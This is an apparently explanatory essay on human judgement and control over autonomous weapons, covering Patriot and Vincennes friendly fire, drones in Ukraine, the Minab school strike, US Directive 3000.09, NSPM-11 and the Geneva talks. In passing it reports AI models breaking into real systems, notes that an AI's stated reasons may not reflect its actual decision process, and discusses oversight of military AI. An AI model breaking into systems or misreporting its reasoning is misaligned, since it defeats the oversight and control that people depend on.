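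They had about one minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew that shot down the jet had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Because the crew killed two allies while using the system as the army had taught them to, the finding reflects worse on the system and the people who set it up than a crew error would have.

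Patriot also shot down an F/A-18 after classifying it as a ballistic missile, which brought the deaths to three. But it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

When real targets are rare, even a system that rarely makes mistakes can have a poor record like this, because false alarms make up a large share of its engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. But Patriot engaged only nine real missiles, so the two aircraft were 18% of its 11 engagements. The Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable. The nine missiles were also all ballistic, so Patriot's success against them was no reason to trust its warning of an anti-radiation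 missile.

The crews were poorly prepared to question such a warning. Officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied", according to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the army's air-defence chief, Michael Vane, worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", problems that laboratory studies had also found.

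The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control but said that heavy missile attacks would require Patriot's largely automatic design. This conflict is the main difficulty in choosing a level of autonomy for such a weapon. Slowing Patriot down might have saved the Tornado, but it could lead to many more deaths in an attack by dozens of missiles. The board expected future wars to involve aircraft and missiles at the same time, so a commander could not pick one setting for the whole war.

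### Whether to trust the machine or the crew

Crews have more reason to rely on a machine's measurements than on its classifications. This is partly why trusting the machine might have saved the airliner but helped to destroy the Tornado. Aegis measured the airliner's altitude accurately. Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile from its flight path, and that classification depended on assumptions its programmers had made years before the battle or thousands of miles from it.

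Operators also need something to check a system's output against. On the Vincennes, the screen showed an accurate altitude, but the officer advising the captain didn't look at it. The Patriot crew had almost no other information to check, so telling them to be more sceptical would have done little without a better link to headquarters.

*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that decisions made during software development set both crews up to fail. Contractors often design military software with little input from the people who will use it, and by the time those users test it, major changes are too expensive. One study of military aviation accidents attributed 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage. An army psychologist recalled that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, but the army still fielded it.

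Poor design can also make a weapon fail to fire. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The software's timing became less accurate the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about this and had a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system that long without restarting it.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly says that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. The evidence from the Vincennes partly supports this. The large display the captain was using couldn't show altitude, and the investigators recommended changing it. They also recommended making the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft automatically. But one officer ignored the correct altitude on his own console, and better design might not have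 helped him.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He gave permission to fire, and his platoon wounded two of its own men. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions but can't replace human judgement in ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where conditions are less ambiguous.

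Ramos is probably right that a city street is harder for a machine to interpret than the sky. But the Vincennes and Patriot batteries shot down civilian and friendly aircraft, partly because airliners, fighters and missiles were sharing the same airspace. Ramos's own mistake also shows that human judgement can fail when every source seems to agree.

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Whether drones now kill people whom no human selected depends partly on what counts as selection. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion article from November, describes two reported cases.

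In 2024, ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets and that "everything will be dead" in the area the user selected. Press reports describe the attack as a one-time test.

In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis found that it had no link to an operator and was steering itself with a commercial Nvidia chip. It failed to fly clear of a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

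CSIS, by contrast, says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that can take a goal, plan its route, navigate without GPS, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike it. CSIS thinks Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. Later, the same paper says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim unless "fully autonomous" refers to a lower level of autonomy.

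The reports and the stricter CSIS judgement can both be true. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, people chose the area at Bakhmut and the drones chose whom to attack there. That would meet the US definition of an autonomous weapon, which requires only that it select and engage targets without further human action. But testing a weapon once is different from fielding it, and the drones may not have been able to do everything on CSIS's list. Weapons that meet the US definition also existed long before the war in Ukraine. Besides the Phalanx gun, ARI lists Aegis, Patriot and Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air until it finds a target.

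The Zaporizhzhia case is weaker evidence of a machine selecting its victims. People chose what the drone should destroy, and it seems to have killed the civilians by crashing in the wrong place, as a badly aimed shell might. Because the drone was autonomous, no pilot had the chance to see the building and steer around it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that in such cases the operators choose a category of target rather than a particular victim, which makes it hard to prove that anyone intended the deaths. Both accounts are second-hand, and the Bakhmut one depends heavily on a manufacturer that has a financial interest in selling drones.

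### The school in Minab

AI can also influence a strike that a person approves. CSIS thinks the software that combines intelligence and assigns targets now matters more than the drone that delivers the explosive. The US military's main software of this kind is Palantir's Maven Smart System. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). A strike on a school in Minab during the war killed about 120 children.

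The deaths and the use of Maven in the campaign are the best-established parts of the account. Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so these explanations cannot be checked against an official account.

The software's role is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its product was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

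Outdated intelligence could have caused the strike even if the software worked as designed and a person approved the target. Suppose a database lists a building as a military site years after it has become a school. A program that works correctly could still recommend the building as a target, and an officer who checks the recommendation against the same database will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, she needs what the Patriot crew needed, an independent source, such as a recent photograph, and enough time to look at it.

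A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Each review could have taken longer, because many people can work at once and may have prepared targets well in advance. To judge whether human approval was a meaningful check at Minab, investigators would have to establish who reviewed the target, how long they spent and how old their information was.

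## Human judgement and human control in the rules on weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so how closely a person must check a target depends on older laws of war and on each country's own rules. The argument over new rules is mostly about two standards. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while campaigners and many other governments want meaningful human control.

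An invented case shows how the standards differ. At noon a commander releases an armed drone with orders to destroy any mobile air-defence radar of a certain model. The drone may search a square ten kilometres on each side for up to two hours. The enemy then jams the drone's radio link. At one o'clock the drone finds a radar on a lorry and destroys it.

The commander chose the type of target, the area and the time limit, but not this lorry, and she could not have called off the attack. Her information about the area was also an hour old. In that time, people could have walked to the lorry from four kilometres away.

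### What the US standard permits

The US standard comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after activation, even if an operator can override it. The drone meets this definition because nobody selected the lorry for it.

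The directive does not prohibit these weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgement, which they can do before launch, as the commander in the example did at noon. The directive therefore doesn't require a person in the loop or, for some weapons, even on the loop. Otherwise, it would not need a procedure for approving weapons that select targets without further intervention.

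It does require a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended, and to break off or get further input from an operator if it can't. A drone would break this rule if it was still hunting for radars at three o'clock, but not if it struck the right model of radar at one o'clock, even if nobody had looked at the lorry first.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon's surroundings, its purpose, the time available and how the weapon might fail.

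A good argument for this flexibility is that a rule strict enough for a drone over a town would make a ship's missile defences useless. But without a minimum, people outside the Pentagon will struggle to show that a particular weapon allows too little judgement.

### Senior review and its exemptions

The directive's main safeguard is that a weapon must pass two reviews, each by three senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review it before formal development. For the second review, before the armed forces field the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

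In the first review, these officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anyone or anything that isn't a target. They also check that there are plans for realistic tests and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. In the second review, they check the test results, the operators' training, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially.

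Four kinds of weapon don't need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect staffed bases and crewed ships, vehicles or aircraft from attacks that come very fast or in large numbers
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

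The two exemptions for defence cover weapons that target equipment, not people. Exempt weapons still have to go through testing and legal review.

The exemptions for defence exist because time is short, and they don't mean that the weapons are safe. Patriot batteries, which seem to qualify, shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need. Such needs arise mostly in wartime, when a rushed weapon is also most likely to face conditions it wasn't tested in.

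The directive doesn't cover mines, cyber weapons or anything that is not a weapon system. It probably also excludes software that only recommends targets to an officer, although a bad recommendation can lead to the same deaths as a drone selecting the wrong target.

It is hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it. Just Security thinks that, on a natural reading of the directive, the United States does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapons. That goes further than the text, which allows any weapon that passes the review. Just Security also notes that nobody has reported the deployment of such a weapon, though the department has not directly denied one.

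*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that the Pentagon doesn't always closely follow its own AI guidance in weapons and other projects.

### When a target counts as chosen

Whether an attack drone needs senior review depends on who selected its target. An operator can select one vehicle or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Choosing a general class of targets or a particular model of tank doesn't count as selecting a target. The drone in the example is autonomous because it was ordered to attack any radar of one model. If the commander had picked out three radar lorries on a reconnaissance video and sent the same drone after them, it would have counted as a semi-autonomous weapon.

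Just Security suggests that very broad classes, such as "any armored vehicle", might not be specific enough, but the directive excludes them outright. In Just Security's other, harder example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The brigade selected those tanks, but the drones must now identify which tanks in the area belonged to the formation. The directive does not settle whether they may attempt this, and if they misidentify a tank, they will attack a target that nobody selected.

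A weapon's category also depends on how the armed forces intend to use it. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, and the company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack, which puts a person in the loop. Just Security concludes that the armed forces use the drones as semi-autonomous weapons, although they could be used as autonomous ones.

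Under the directive, commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. The rule matters because the technical change may be small. If an enemy jams the link to drones that could attack without an operator, the unit using them will be under pressure to allow it.

### Sharkey's five levels

In the mid-2010s, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, set out five levels of human control over weapons. The last column of the table is inferred from the directive's definitions and applies to a drone used for attack.

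| Level | How the target is chosen | Sharkey's view | Under the US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target and starts the attack | Acceptable | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| 3 | A program chooses a target and a person must approve it | Rejected | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
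| 4 | A program chooses a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Rejected | Supervised autonomous, needs senior review |
| 5 | A program chooses a target and attacks | Rejected | Autonomous, needs senior review |

Sharkey draws the line between levels 2 and 3 and wants to rule out everything below it. The directive draws its line between levels 3 and 4, and only refers weapons below that line to senior officials.

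They disagree most about level 3, which many people would consider the safe option because it keeps a person in the loop for every attack. Sharkey rejects it because of automation bias. Once a program has proposed a target, he argues, people tend to look for evidence that it is right and overlook missing evidence. He rejects level 4 for the same reason, and because its short time limit gives people even less time to doubt the program's choice.

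Paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands a coding agent showed them, which supports his worry. But his distinction between levels 2 and 3 seems too sharp. In the vehicle-planning experiment, people who saw the software's reasons and uncertainties, and could check its recommendations against separate messages, rejected most of the bad ones. A level 2 operator who must choose from three wrong targets with no other information may do much worse. The number of targets the program offers probably matters less than whether the operator can check them and is free to refuse them all.

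Sharkey treats defensive guns such as Phalanx as a separate class. He considers them more acceptable if they stay in a fixed position, operate where there are few civilians and have somebody watching who can shut them down.

### What meaningful human control would permit

Sharkey would reject the commander's drone because it is at level 5, but other supporters of meaningful human control might not. Roff and Moyes require a human legal judgement about each attack, so their answer depends on whether a two-hour search of 100 square kilometres can count as a single attack. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the drone could be under human control if it reliably responded to the facts that matter, including civilians next to the lorry, and the commander understood it well enough to be responsible for what it did.

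The ICRC published a more detailed proposal in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use, and require supervision with a chance to intervene in time. A drone that targets radars might not fall under either ban. But nobody could supervise it once the enemy had jammed its link, so the ICRC's rules would probably forbid the attack at one o'clock.

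Supporters of meaningful human control mostly want a minimum that applies to every army, which need not require a person to approve every shot. The US standard instead lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate for each weapon. Until supporters agree on the minimum, however, their standard can be as vague as the American one.

### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, as the administration calls the defense secretary, 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that. The memorandum promotes faster adoption of AI and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy".

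Some in Congress thought 90 days was too short. In a letter that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly-fire incidents. He also warned that US forces could lose access to foreign bases and airspace after such an incident, so an adversary would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one.

The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. The 2023 text is therefore the best public guide to the US standard, but it may no longer be in force.

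The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action when necessary. An operator who can see which radars a drone has destroyed, and can order it home, has this ability even without knowing why the drone chose them. The 2023 directive also requires technology and data sources that relevant personnel can explain. The memorandum neither requires nor forbids the Pentagon to keep that requirement.

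The commander's drone would not have been controllable even in this limited sense while its link was jammed. But the Pentagon could argue that monitoring the outcomes includes studying an attack afterwards and correcting the software before the next one, because the definition sets no deadline for corrections.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, describes this as a ban on vendors "pulling the plug". In February the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over several issues, including the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

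As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year at a time.

Commanders have good reason to want this clause. If a supplier objected to a mission and shut down its software partway through, soldiers could die, and an enemy might find a way to trigger the same shutdown. But a supplier may be the first to discover that its model is unsafe. Anthropic took until August to find one of the incidents in which its models broke into real systems, even though it was reviewing its own records. Under the clause, a supplier that found a similar fault in a military model could warn the government but could not act alone, so stopping the model would depend on officials taking the warning seriously.

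### The Senate committee's framework

Congress considered putting its own requirements into law. Senator Mark Kelly introduced *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill on human judgement in the use of force by autonomous weapons, the day before Trump signed the memorandum. The Senate Armed Services Committee included substantial parts of Kelly's proposal in its draft of the annual defence bill, but took most of the draft's language on autonomous weapons from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

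The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added some detail. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons and related AI systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an operation
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
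- give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic used to select targets
- comply with the laws of war, treaties, rules of engagement and department policy

Applied strictly, the first two requirements would go further than the directive. The commander's drone would fail them, because nobody could supervise or stop it after the enemy jammed its link. But a system might count as one that "allows" supervision if it merely has a working radio when it leaves the factory. If so, the drone would comply, and the requirement would have the least effect in the conditions where armed forces most want autonomy.

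Records of targeting logic would mainly help investigators. Investigators were able to reconstruct the shooting down of the Iranian airliner in 1988 because the ship's computers had recorded what its sensors detected. A similar record from the drone could show whether it had identified the radar correctly or mistaken something else for it. That record would not have helped the commander at one o'clock, though. If a future weapon used an AI model that explained its choices in words, the explanation might not reflect what had determined those choices.

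The committee's draft accepted the spread of these weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also have written the existing review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer abolish the process just by rewriting its directive. Another provision would have set up a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The database could be valuable because near misses are more common than accidents and give engineers more to learn from.

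The draft prohibited using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

Rules like these need people to enforce them. The draft made the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would have cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

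The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had agreed. The resulting bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Its parts on procurement and on research and testing include sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and on standards for autonomous defences against small drones. No section heading in those two parts mentions human judgement or a database of incidents. The negotiators may still have kept the committee's framework, because it could appear in one of the bill's many other parts.

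### The Geneva conference

Any US law would bind only the United States. The main international talks on autonomous weapons have run for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. In 2023, the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding agreement by 2026.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The legal news service Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted one. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents, including the United States and Russia, were able to block the mandate.

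The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. It also cited its own earlier paper, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

Most of the governments taking part replied that the people who wrote the existing laws did not have automated targeting in mind. For example, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires people to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one. In the case of the commander's drone, the commander could not learn anything more about the lorry after noon, including whether it was a military target.

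A defender of the existing law could answer that the commander's duty comes earlier, and that she must not release the drone unless she is confident about what it will find. This is a reasonable reading, but it lets each army decide how much confidence is enough. It also depends heavily on her understanding of the weapon, since she cannot correct a mistake later.

The states agreed on a compromise in which a group of governmental experts will draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who chaired the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots objected that the compromise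 would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

The Swiss description is fair in one respect, because the experts' job is now to produce an actual instrument. But the same countries can block a binding protocol again in 2028. Campaigners for bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions avoided this problem by taking their treaties outside the convention. Those treaties have many members, but the United States and Russia have joined neither. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons face the same choice between weaker rules that the main military powers might accept and stronger rules that they probably would not.

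### Understanding a weapon or only stopping it

These rules and proposals also differ in how much they require people to understand.

| Rule or proposal | What people must understand | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | How the weapon's autonomy works, its capabilities and its limits | Switch its functions on and off, and end attacks if it is a supervised weapon |
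| NSPM-11 | Its operation and outcomes, well enough to monitor them | Take corrective action |
| Senate committee's draft | Enough monitoring data to control it, with its targeting logic on record | Supervise, intervene, end the operation or take manual control |
| Sharkey and his committee | The target and its surroundings at the time of the attack | Suspend or call off the attack quickly |
| ICRC proposal | The weapon's effects, well enough to predict and explain them | Intervene and deactivate it in time |

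NSPM-11 comes closest to requiring only that people be able to stop a system. The directive requires more than its critics might expect, including displays that trained operators can readily understand and clear feedback on the weapon's status. The armed forces must also keep reviewing their training to ensure that operators and commanders understand how the weapon's autonomy works in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it.

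None of these rules clearly requires an operator to know, before a weapon fires, why it chose that particular target. The directive's requirement for explainable technology applies to "relevant personnel", who could be engineers working months later.

For the commander's drone, general understanding matters more than a stop button, because the enemy can disable the button by jamming the link. Suppose the drone recognises radars by their shape and sometimes mistakes the dish on a television van for one. If the commander knows this, she can choose an area without a town in it, or decide not to release the drone. If she doesn't, a stop button will protect the van's crew only while the radio works and somebody is watching.
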